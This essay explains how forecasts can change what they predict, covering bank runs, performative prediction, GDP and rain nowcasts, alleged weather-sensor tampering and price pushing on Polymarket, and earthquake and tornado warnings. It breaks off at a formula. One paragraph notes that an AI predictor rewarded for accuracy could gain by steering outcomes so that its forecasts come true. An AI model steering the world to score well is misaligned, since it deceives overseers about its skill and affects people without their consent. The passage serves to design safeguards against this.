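# Forecast lead time and response time: when a forecast can change what it forecasts

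## Forecasts, lead times and response times: the basic ideas

A forecast can sometimes change the event it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes the failure. This matters to anyone who makes, uses or grades forecasts, because such a forecast is partly an action, and its accuracy no longer measures only foresight. Whether a forecast can have this effect depends on how far ahead it comes, how fast people or machines can act on it, and whether anything they do can affect the event at all. Nothing they do can change an eclipse, for example.

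The total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 shows that even a forecast with a long lead time may be unable to change what it forecasts, since people have no way of moving the Moon. The forecast was about twenty years old by then. Espenak and Meeus (2006), in *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*, published predictions covering 2000 BCE to 3000 CE. NASA's *Eclipses During 2026*, which draws on that canon, put the greatest eclipse at 17:46 Universal Time, just off western Iceland, and darkness reached Keflavik, in south-west Iceland, at 17:47. The forecast did change what people did. One Icelandic hotel took its first booking 14 years ahead and room rates in Reykjavik roughly doubled, according to Gulf News' *'Another world'*, and Spain assigned 25,000 police officers to the event, as Khaleej Times' *Solar eclipse 2026* (2026) reported.

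The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew the same contrast between Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction affects, and an invented bank. His Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, which makes the bank insolvent.

Real bank runs are less clear-cut. In a letter to two regulators dated 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer expressed doubts about the viability of IndyMac, a Californian savings bank. The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. IndyMac was closed on 11 July, and its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), named the run as the immediate cause. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) gives an estimated cost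 to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion. Schumer replied that the public already knew everything in the letter (Center for Public Integrity, 2009). According to ProPublica, the inspector general concluded that the regulator should have classed IndyMac as troubled as early as May, before the letter was written.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test under which a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Some banks fail simply because they are insolvent, and people expect them to fail for that reason. Nobody can rerun July 2008 without the letter to test whether it caused the failure. The letter probably affected when the bank failed, but it is much less clear that the bank would have survived without it.

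### The timing terms

Suppose someone had released a forecast on 26 June 2008 that IndyMac would close by 11 July. This example illustrates the terms below.

| Term | Meaning | In the IndyMac case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome time | The moment at which the target's value becomes fixed | 11 July, when the regulator closed the bank |
| Lead time (L) | The time from the forecast's release to the outcome time | 15 days |
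| Reporting time | The moment at which someone publishes the value | The same day |
| Responder | Any person, institution or machine that acts on the forecast, including the forecaster | Depositors, and possibly the regulators |
| Response time | The time a responder needs to receive the forecast, decide and act | From the release to a given depositor's withdrawal |
| Effect delay | The time from an action to its effect on the target | From the withdrawals to the point at which the bank could not meet further demands |

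Response time is a distribution, since some depositors read the news at breakfast and others hear of it a week later. The fastest responses matter more in a bank run. Biggs explains that each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to believe the bank is insolvent, so the quickest responders prompt slower ones to withdraw too. The run on IndyMac grew in roughly this way. American Banker reported fears of a self-fulfilling prophecy when withdrawals stood at only $100 million.

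Outcome time and reporting time coincide for a bank closure, but for many statistics they are weeks or months apart. A country's output for a quarter is fixed when the quarter ends, and the statistical office publishes its figure later. An estimate released in between comes too late to change that output. It is called a *nowcast*, a term that covers estimates of the present, the very near future, and past quantities not yet published.

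### Isolated and reflexive targets

Let Y be the target and F the forecast. Weather services announce rain mostly when rain is on its way, so rain falls more often on days with a rain forecast. That association, written P(Y | F), is no evidence that forecasts cause rain. The causal question needs a different expression, P(Y | do(F)), in notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It means the probability distribution of Y if someone sets the forecast to F, regardless of the evidence, and releases it into an otherwise unchanged world. If someone chose each day's forecast at random, rain would be as frequent after a forecast of rain as after a forecast of dry weather. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a paper on how to learn the causal effects of predictions from data, explicitly describes deploying a predictive model as an intervention in Pearl's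 sense.

A target is *isolated* when its distribution is the same whatever forecast comes out:

P(Y | do(F = f)) = P(Y | do(F = g)) for every pair of forecasts f and g.

A target is *reflexive* when at least two forecasts would lead to different distributions of the target. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define what it means for a target to be "forecast-invariant" given another variable A. An isolated target is one that is forecast-invariant without any A.

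The definition covers the whole distribution of outcomes, so it is stricter than requiring the influence S(L) to be zero. S(L) measures only how far the expected outcome moves per unit change in the forecast at lead time L. A forecast might leave a share's average price unchanged and still make the price more volatile.

Isolation also depends on who sees the forecast. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which may have a great deal. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the modern field, begins from that distinction. But even a forecast that only a few people see can change its target if they act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) includes a clinical example in which a model predicts a patient's death, the medical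 team sees the high score and withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and self-consistent forecasts

R(p) is the probability of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability p for it. For an isolated target, R(p) is the same for every p. The numbers that follow are invented.

A *self-fulfilling* forecast brings about the outcome it describes. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of failing. A forecaster publishes a forecast of 90%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 90%.

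A *self-defeating* forecast (Merton's term was "suicidal prophecy") causes a reaction that makes it wrong. For example, a hospital's model gives a discharged patient a 40% chance of readmission, a nurse follows up, and the chance falls to 10%. Fybish and Susnjak also use readmission as their example, and here the hospital wanted the forecast to fail. Boeken and colleagues write the condition formally as F ≠ P(Y | do(F)). That condition alone is too broad, because an ordinary mistake about an eclipse would also satisfy it. The definition must also require that the reaction to the forecast is what makes it wrong.

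A *self-consistent* forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it. If R(p) is the chance of an event when the published forecast is p, a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point, where R(p) = p. Suppose the chance of a jam on a main road is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, because drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. If the published forecast is 80%, jams will occur 32% of the time. A forecast of 50% is self-consistent, because jams will then occur 50% of the time.

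Self-consistency may not settle which forecast to publish, because an event can have more than one self-consistent forecast. If depositors at the bank above stay calm on reading 5%, the chance of failure is 5% when the forecast says 5% and 90% when it says 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, under which the bank is likely to survive.

In other cases no self-consistent forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and without it cases always soar. Any forecast above one half, such as 90%, therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast, such as 20%, leads to many, so no forecast matches its outcome. This happens because the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses one half. If the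 outcome responds continuously to the forecast, a self-consistent forecast must exist, as Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon proved in 1954. They were answering Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts could not in general be accurate.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem in their Covid example by using a *conditional forecast*, which gives the outcome for each possible response instead of one overall number. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whichever policy the government then picks. The method works when the forecast affects the outcome only through that response and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome.

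A forecaster's good record cannot show that the target is isolated from the forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions for outcomes in a bounded range, however the predictions influence those outcomes. Calibrated here means that events given a chance of roughly 70% happen roughly 70% of the time, with neighbouring forecasts counted together. The predictions may have to be random, and they may be worthless. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between publishing 50% and 51%. Publishing 50% always leads to many cases and publishing 51% to few, so over many rounds cases soar half the time, close to the average forecast. An observer who rounded every forecast to the nearest ten per cent would see a well-calibrated forecaster and no sign that the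 forecasts determined the policy. An observer who separated the two numbers would see that cases soared after every forecast of 50% and never after one of 51%, so neither number was calibrated by itself.

### Performative prediction

In machine learning, this problem is called *performative prediction*, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. They borrowed it from the philosophy of language, where an utterance is performative if saying it performs an act, as "I apologize" does. Their standard example is a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

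Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces that distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the model, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once the model with those parameters is in use. The measure of a model's quality is then its *performative risk*,

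PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

which is the average loss ℓ, or prediction error, on the data that the model itself has helped to produce. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the ordinary static problem returns; this is the counterpart of an isolated target. The counterpart of a self-consistent forecast is a *performatively stable* model, one that no alternative beats on the data that follow from its own deployment.

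Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, a model can score well in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model with the one in use when the current data were collected. The new model can fit current conditions better, which is learning in the usual sense. It can also shift people towards behaviour on which its loss is lower, which they call *steering*.

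Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the distribution map in the basic model doesn't specify how long people take to react. At some point after deployment the distribution becomes D(θ), and it stays there until the next deployment. A target fixed one second after deployment would therefore have the same D(θ) as one fixed ten years after, although hardly anyone could have reacted within a second. Actual reaction times vary widely. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in the routes that navigation systems recommend, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a new scoring model. Brown and colleagues extend the basic model by letting the distribution change in steps, each depending on the one before.

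### The proposal: a target fixed before anyone can respond

Timing may offer a safeguard against a forecast changing what it forecasts. If a target's value becomes fixed before anyone can respond to the forecast, the target should be isolated from it, even if people care a lot about the target and could have done much to change it with more notice.

Epidemiologists have relied on a version of this idea. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts of cases and deaths from thirteen teams in late 2020, at lead times of one to four weeks. They concentrated their evaluation on one and two weeks because they expected the numbers over that time to be "largely unaffected by yet unknown changes in public health interventions". They assumed this rather than finding it, and they allowed for some effect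 by writing "largely". Their concern also went beyond reflexivity, since a lockdown that a government would have ordered anyway can ruin a forecast that had no influence. A short lead time protects against both reflexivity and these independent changes in policy.

A forecast can influence its target only if some responder has both enough time to act and a means of affecting the target. The responder has enough time if the response time plus the effect delay is shorter than the lead time. The eclipse forecast met the first condition by two decades but failed the second, because no one can alter an eclipse. A forecast of a football score released one second before the final whistle fails the first condition, although the players could have affected the score with an hour's notice. IndyMac's depositors met both conditions, since they had fifteen days and could withdraw their deposits.

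A forecast can meet both conditions and still have no influence, since people may ignore it or behave the same way whatever it is. But a forecast that fails either condition cannot have any influence, and the proposal relies on this. It therefore depends on the claim that nobody can respond fast enough, and a single quick responder with enough leverage can defeat it.

If an AI system is built only to predict, rewarding it for accuracy can also reward it for steering the outcome, because a forecast that makes itself come true scores as well as an accurate forecast that had no effect on the outcome. If the target is isolated, the system can't steer it and can improve its score only by predicting better.

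## Step one: state what is being forecast and when it is settled

A short lead time can protect a forecast from its own influence only if the forecaster knows exactly what the target is and when its value becomes final. "The storm" is too vague to be a target, because a storm produces an amount of rain, instrument readings, a number of deaths and sometimes a change in prices. These become final at different times, and a warning can change only some of them.

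### One storm, four targets

On 15 March 2025 a storm over Walthall County, Mississippi, produced a tornado rated EF4, the second-highest rating on the American scale. In *MW-Nowcast*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the storm to test a rain-forecasting system built at Microsoft. They give the toll as three deaths, eight injuries and about $5.0 million in reported property damage.

That day was a Saturday, so stock exchanges were closed until Monday. The table adds an invented insurer with many policies in the county and compares a storm warning on Saturday morning with a forecast of the insurer's losses on Sunday.

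| Target | When it becomes final | Can Saturday's warning change it? | Can Sunday's forecast change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain that fell on the county | Saturday night | No | No |
| Peak rain rate in the radar record | When the archive closes | Only if someone interferes with the radar or its data | Only if someone alters the data |
| Deaths and injuries | Mostly on Saturday | Yes | Barely |
| Opening price of the insurer's shares | Monday morning | Yes | Yes |

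The rain and the radar record are separate targets because radar measures rain indirectly. It measures how strongly raindrops reflect a pulse, and software converts the echo into a rain rate. Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues (2025) note in *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* that flocks of birds, wind farms and the sun can produce false echoes. The EF4 grade is even less direct, because surveyors infer the wind speed from the damage. The same tornado over empty fields might have received a lower grade.

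Forecasts of damage should also separate deaths from property damage. People can take shelter even when a tornado warning gives them only minutes, but nobody can strengthen a roof in that time. A warning that short can therefore change the number of deaths but not most of the property damage. Flooding should likewise be separated from rain. Wang and colleagues list managing drainage systems among the uses of a rain forecast, and a town that starts its pumps in time can lower the water in an underpass, although it can't reduce the rain.

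The share price is the easiest of the four to move. If traders believe a forecast of the losses, they can move the price without affecting the storm or the damage. By Sunday the damage was done, but the insurer's opening share price was not yet fixed.

### Rain nowcasts

The World Meteorological Organization defines nowcasting as local weather prediction from the present to six hours ahead. The simplest method measures how patches of rain have moved across recent radar images and assumes they will keep moving the same way. It fails when storms grow, break up or form where there was no rain, and a downpour can develop and vanish in under half an hour.

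MW-Nowcast, the system that Wang and colleagues describe, uses the last nine radar images, taken ten minutes apart, to predict the next 36, which cover six hours. One part of the model makes a single prediction of the storm's overall structure, such as where a band of rain lies and which way it points. Another part turns random noise into plausible local detail, which the system adds to that prediction. Repeating this with new noise gives several possible forecasts, called an ensemble. If most of them show intense rain over the same valley, the forecaster can be more confident that it will fall there.

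The usual measure of skill is the critical success index (CSI), which *AlignPre* (2026) defines as

CSI = H / (H + M + F),

where H counts the map squares in which the system correctly forecast rain above some threshold, M the squares where such rain fell without a forecast, and F the false alarms. A perfect forecast scores 1. In *FusionCast* (2026), the system of that name scores 0.784 for very light rain ten minutes ahead and 0.534 two hours ahead. A method that extrapolates the movement of the rain falls from 0.680 to 0.340.

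Heavy rain is much harder to forecast. The system in *ForeSay* (2026) scores 0.136 for heavy rain on Swedish data and 0.036 on American data, which is still better than the earlier system of the same type. A score of 0.036 means that of every 1,000 squares where heavy rain was forecast, occurred or both, only 36 had both. The index counts a slightly misplaced storm twice, as a miss where the rain fell and as a false alarm where it was forecast but didn't fall.

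Wang and colleagues relax this by also counting a forecast as correct if the rain falls within a small neighbourhood of squares. They tested 4,000 radar sequences from each of the United States, Europe and China. For rain of at least 64 millimetres an hour, the rival methods had almost no skill after about three hours, while MW-Nowcast kept some skill for all six hours. *StormDiT* (2026) also reports some skill at six hours for severe storms in China. The papers' data and thresholds differ too much to rank the systems by their scores.

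All these scores fall as the lead time grows because small errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere grow with time. The fall is not a sign of reflexivity, since people who read the forecast cannot affect the rain, cloud seeding aside.

Lead time starts when a forecast is released, so slow computing shortens it. The high-resolution global forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts takes several hours to produce, so its prediction for the first hour comes out after that hour has passed. According to Agrawal and colleagues, anyone who wants to know about the next hour has to use, at best, the forecast's prediction for seven hours ahead. Their system, Global MetNet, works mainly from satellite data and runs in less than a minute. It forecasts 12 hours ahead in 15-minute steps, and Google Search already uses it.

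### GDP nowcasts

A GDP nowcast estimates growth in gross domestic product for a quarter that is partly or wholly over. The best-known American example is GDPNow, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It forecasts the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first published estimate of growth in real (inflation-adjusted) GDP, which normally comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends. The Bureau reports growth as an annualised rate, which is how much GDP would grow over a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace.

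GDPNow divides GDP into 13 components, such as housebuilding and business investment in equipment. For each component, the model uses the monthly figures already published and statistical forecasts for the missing months. It then combines the components according to their share of GDP. Each new official figure replaces one of the forecasts. Suppose August retail sales, published in mid-September, are stronger than the model projected, and its estimate of consumer spending growth rises from 2% to 3%. Consumer spending makes up a little over two-thirds of American GDP, so the nowcast rises by about 0.7 percentage points. The August purchases happened weeks earlier, so only the estimate of them has changed.

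On any given date, people can influence only the days of the quarter that remain. If a share s of the quarter is left, and output over those days turns out a per cent higher than it would have been, annualised growth rises by roughly 4 × s × a percentage points. The factor of four comes from annualising. For the quarter from July to September, with a = 1:

| Nowcast released at the end of | Share of the quarter left | Change in annualised growth |
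|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 66% | about 2.7 points |
| 15 August | 50% | about 2 points |
| 15 September | 16% | about 0.7 points |
| 30 September | None | None |

The last column shows how much room is left for influence, but a nowcast's likely effect is far smaller. A 1% change in the output of the American economy is very large, and few firms would change their production because of a nowcast. If the fastest of those firms took three weeks to change their output, a nowcast released on 15 September would be too late to affect the quarter.

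### Why a settled quantity is isolated

A nowcast published after a quarter ends can't change that quarter's output, because a cause can't come after its effect. If Y is third-quarter output and F is a nowcast published on 15 October, then P(Y | do(F = f)) is the same for every f, no matter how many people read the nowcast or how powerful they are.

People can, however, act on a forecast before it is published. A firm might cut production in September because it expects October's nowcast to be gloomy. The practice of publishing nowcasts then affects output, but the October number itself does not, because the firm would have made the same cut whatever that number turned out to be.

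A nowcast of a finished quarter cannot change the quantity it estimates, but it can affect targets that are still open, such as bond prices on the afternoon it is published or output in the following quarter.

### When the published figure can still change

Forecasters often name a quantity but grade themselves against a published figure, which becomes final later than the quantity itself. For example, the official estimate of third-quarter output can be influenced until the statistical office publishes it, and later versions of the estimate can be influenced for years.

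Revisions can be large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that the American economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised the fall to more than 8%. These revisions came from better data, so they didn't make the figure reflexive. It would become reflexive if, for example, statisticians rechecked a number only because it was far from published forecasts.

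Statistical offices also change how they compile a figure. In 2013 the Bureau began to count research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP for past years although actual production had not changed. A less innocent case is Argentina, where the government intervened in the national statistics institute in 2007. For years afterwards official inflation ran far below independent estimates, which saved the government money because payments on part of the national debt rose with the official index. The government did not need a forecast to prompt this, but a government that wanted to prove a forecast wrong could use the same method.

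Finally, someone can tamper with the measurement itself.

### The Paris temperature readings

The prediction market Polymarket lets people bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day. In early April 2026, it settled these bets on readings from an automatic weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On 6 April the temperature reading rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes, to 22.5°C, and then fell back, according to the Greek daily ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026), which draws on the French broadcaster BFMTV. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) puts the rise at about 7 p.m., after an afternoon average of 18°C. A Polymarket account only a few days old collected more than $14,000.

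On 15 April, the station had recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was cooling when the reading jumped again, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity fell sharply (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). One trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's high. The trader staked $119, made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account (NPR, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, 2026). The contracts for the two days together drew about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual amount.

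Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings about one of its instruments as well as on the sensor data. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that the company made no announcement and did not reverse the payouts.

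The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ also announced that it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website on 16 July for promoting illegal gambling. No arrest or charge over the sensor seems to have been reported by November 2026.

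The jumps in the readings, the payouts, the complaint and the change of station are established, and tampering is strongly suspected. No nearby station recorded either jump, and two meteorologists told BFMTV that natural conditions could hardly explain them. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket*, states as fact that someone hacked the probe to fix bets, but the regulator wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". The hairdryer story in many headlines began as speculation on internet forums, though Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* notes that the sensor stands by a public road. Nobody has publicly shown who heated the sensor, if anyone did, or that the winning bettors were involved.

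Whatever the inquiry finds, the case shows why the wording of a target matters. The bets were on the highest reading from a single station, which could still change that evening. A weather forecaster could have treated the day's high in Paris as settled by then, because the warmest part of the day was over and nobody could have warmed the air over the city by 5°C.

The odds may also have provided a motive. A $119 stake that returns $21,517 implies traders gave the bet about a 0.5 per cent chance of winning. The less likely traders think an outcome is, the more someone can win by betting on it and then bringing it about. A confident public forecast of a reading can therefore make tampering with the reading more profitable.

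### Prices that people can push

When the target is a price, traders can change it by buying and selling, without tampering with the measurement. Polymarket also offers a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. Net order flow, the imbalance between buying and selling, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The price partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the traders were pushing the price rather than reacting to news.

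The pushes seem to have decided many bets. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a large push went against it. Dai and colleagues infer manipulation from the pattern of trades and profits, since they can't observe what the traders intended. They argue that hedging is an unlikely explanation, because a nearly decided bet leaves little risk to hedge.

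Changing the definition of the target largely stopped this. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which it soon set as the average over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, the 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the windows with large pushes. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000.

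### A checklist for writing down a target

1. **Quantity.** Give the unit, the place and the period, and say whether the target is the event itself or a record of it. "The highest temperature in Paris" and "the highest reading at Charles de Gaulle" are different targets.
2. **Source of record.** Name the instrument or office, and the version of the figure. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co.*, reports that Kalshi, another prediction market, will settle some of its weather bets on The Weather Company's data. For GDP, say whether the first estimate or a later revision counts.
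3. **Moment or average.** If the value comes from a single moment, consider whether an average over a longer period would be harder to push.
4. **Times.** Write down when the event is over, when the record becomes final and when someone publishes it. Count the lead time up to whichever of these settles the chosen target.
5. **People with access.** List who can still change the event after the release, and who can change the record. For a bet on which words a company will use on an earnings call, the list includes the speaker, as Coinbase's call in October 2025 showed.
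6. **Fallback.** Decide in advance what will count if the record is missing, late or in dispute. After a government shutdown, the Bureau of Economic Analysis cancelled its advance estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 and published its first figure on 23 December, so a forecast of "the advance estimate" had nothing to settle it.

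## Step two: estimate the response time and compare it with the lead time

After writing down the target and its outcome time, the forecaster can calculate the lead time from the release date. The forecaster then compares the lead time with the response time, which is how long people need to act on the forecast and affect the target.

Seismologists make this comparison for earthquake alerts. Minson, in *The Theoretical and Observational Limits of Earthquake Early Warning*, subtracts the time people need to take precautions from the time between an alert's arrival and the shaking. If the result is positive, people can use the alert. A forecaster who wants an isolated target hopes for a negative result for every possible responder.

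### The stages of a response

The table divides a response into six stages. The example is an invented Texas factory whose electricity supplier warns it that demand will peak the next day.

| Stage | What happens | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The forecaster gathers data and produces the forecast | The supplier predicts a peak for tomorrow afternoon |
| Delivery | The forecast reaches the responder | An email arrives |
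| Belief | The responder judges whether it is credible | The manager remembers how many earlier warnings were wrong |
| Decision | The responder chooses what to do | The manager weighs the saving against lost production |
| Action | The responder does it | Staff shut down two furnaces |
| Effect | The action changes the target | Demand on the grid falls |

Detection happens before the release, so it isn't part of the response time. The four stages from delivery to action make up the response time, and the last stage is the effect delay. For electricity, the effect delay is almost zero because demand falls as soon as a furnace shuts off. A firm that hires staff because of a growth forecast may wait months before its output rises.

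Belief and decision are the hardest stages to time. Government Technology cites a 1990 review by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who found that people go through a definite process between hearing a warning and acting on it. Someone who receives an alert within two seconds may still take ten minutes to move.

### Earthquake alerts

An earthquake alert can change the number of injuries if people have time to get under a table, but it can't change the shaking, which nobody can stop.

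Alerts are possible because electronic signals travel faster than seismic waves. The strong shaking usually arrives with the S waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much of that time an ideal alert system could give people. Their system locates an earthquake instantly and tracks its size without error, but it can't predict at the start how large the earthquake will become, because large and small earthquakes begin alike.

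That limit matters most for strong shaking, which occurs only if the earthquake is very close or has grown very large. For each distance, Minson and colleagues found the smallest magnitude that would produce a given level of shaking. They assumed that a system could recognise an earthquake of that magnitude halfway through its growth, and calculated the warning time from then until the S waves arrive. For light shaking (2% of the acceleration due to gravity) at 100 kilometres, the earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7. The system could recognise this after 4 seconds, which leaves nearly 25 seconds of warning. For strong shaking (10% of gravity) at 65 kilometres, the earthquake must reach magnitude 8. Recognising that takes about 18 seconds, and by then the S waves have almost arrived.

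Minson and colleagues also worked through an unusually favourable case, a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and ruptures south towards San Francisco. The last column below subtracts 5 seconds because, in their example, the system needs 2 seconds to detect the earthquake and deliver the alert, and the user needs 3 seconds to act.

| Shaking forecast for San Francisco | Warning from an ideal system | Time to spare |
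|---|---|---|
| Light (2% of gravity) | 48 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Moderate (5%) | 33 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Strong (10%) | 19 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Very strong (20%) | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |

People can gain lead time by acting on a less certain forecast. If they wait for a forecast of very strong shaking, they have time to duck under a desk but not to leave a tall building. Acting on a forecast of light shaking gives them much longer, but the action will usually be unnecessary, because most earthquakes that shake a city lightly never grow into large ones.

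A few seconds are enough for some useful actions. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* gives the example of getting off a ladder, and Meier, quoted in USGS's *Earthquake early warning*, lists putting down saws or chemicals, and slowing trains.

Real systems are slower than the ideal one. Google's system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in Android phones and sends alerts to other phones nearby. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that, among alert recipients who gave feedback, about 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it. For about half of them, detection and delivery took up all the time before the shaking, leaving none to decide what to do. These people chose to answer, so the shares among all recipients may differ.

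The same system did better in the 2025 magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds. But warnings were shorter near the source, where shaking is strongest and injuries are most likely. A median over millions of distant users shows little about how many injuries the alert could have prevented.

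Acting on forecasts of weaker shaking doesn't add warning time everywhere, either. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays a magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, with a typical delay in delivering alerts. In the replay, alerts reached places very close to the epicentre at almost the same time whether the system waited for a forecast of weak or stronger shaking.

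### Tornado warnings

People have minutes rather than seconds to respond to a tornado warning. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) compares warnings and casualties for tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer lead times killed more people than tornadoes with no warning, other things being equal.

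If most people who are going to take shelter have done so within 15 minutes, more warning would help little, but that alone would not explain a rise in deaths. Longer notice may also give people time to do something more dangerous. Simmons raised this possibility in Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, after tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri killed 23 people, eight of them in cars. A car is much more dangerous than a house in a tornado, but Simmons did not know whether the eight were trying to outrun the storm or happened to be driving.

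The pattern may also come partly from the tornadoes themselves. A violent tornado that stays on the ground for a long time kills more people and also gives forecasters more time to warn the towns in its path. Long lead times would then go with more deaths even if every extra minute of warning helped. Simmons and Sutter had no information on how people died, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Their data support the claim that 15 minutes is enough for many people to protect themselves, but are much weaker evidence that longer warnings do harm.

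Past false alarms affect the belief stage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas by the share of their tornado warnings that proved false. Where that share is one standard deviation higher, tornadoes kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. This effect is about as large as that of lead time. Issuing warnings earlier, on weaker evidence, may therefore cancel the benefit of the extra time, because more false alarms make people less likely to believe the warnings.

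### Evacuation warnings

An evacuation warning must reach nearly everyone in an area, so its slowest stage may be delivery. In the late 1980s, Rogers and Sorensen, in *Diffusion of emergency warning*, modelled how such warnings spread around hazardous facilities. They used a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to hear the news. In its simplest form,

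n(t) = N / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where n(t) is the share of people who have heard the warning after t minutes, N is the largest share it will ever reach, m is the time at which half of that share has heard, and r sets how steep the curve is. N is usually below 100%, and Rogers and Sorensen let it depend on where people are likely to be at each time of day. A radio announcement reaches few people who are asleep, for example.

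Suppose N is 90%, m is 20 minutes and r is 0.2 per minute (invented values). The warning has then reached 11% of people after 10 minutes, 45% after 20, 79% after 30 and 90% after an hour. People who hear it do so after about 20 minutes on average, but a forecaster who assumed that nobody could respond sooner would overlook almost half of them.

Rogers and Sorensen found that a single warning technology was adequate if people had up to an hour. Automatic calls to every telephone in the area gave similar coverage in about 30 minutes. When danger was very close or developed very fast, combining sirens with either automatic calls or radios that sound an alarm was most effective.

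Mobile phones have since made warnings much faster to deliver, as the alert to 16 million people in Türkiye shows. They have sped up the later stages of an evacuation less, because a family that gets the warning immediately still has to believe it, find the children and drive away.

### A simple model of influence

The following model is an illustration. It combines the response times of different groups to give S(L), the influence of a forecast at lead time L:

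S(L) = Σ kᵢ × P(Tᵢ + Dᵢ ≤ L).

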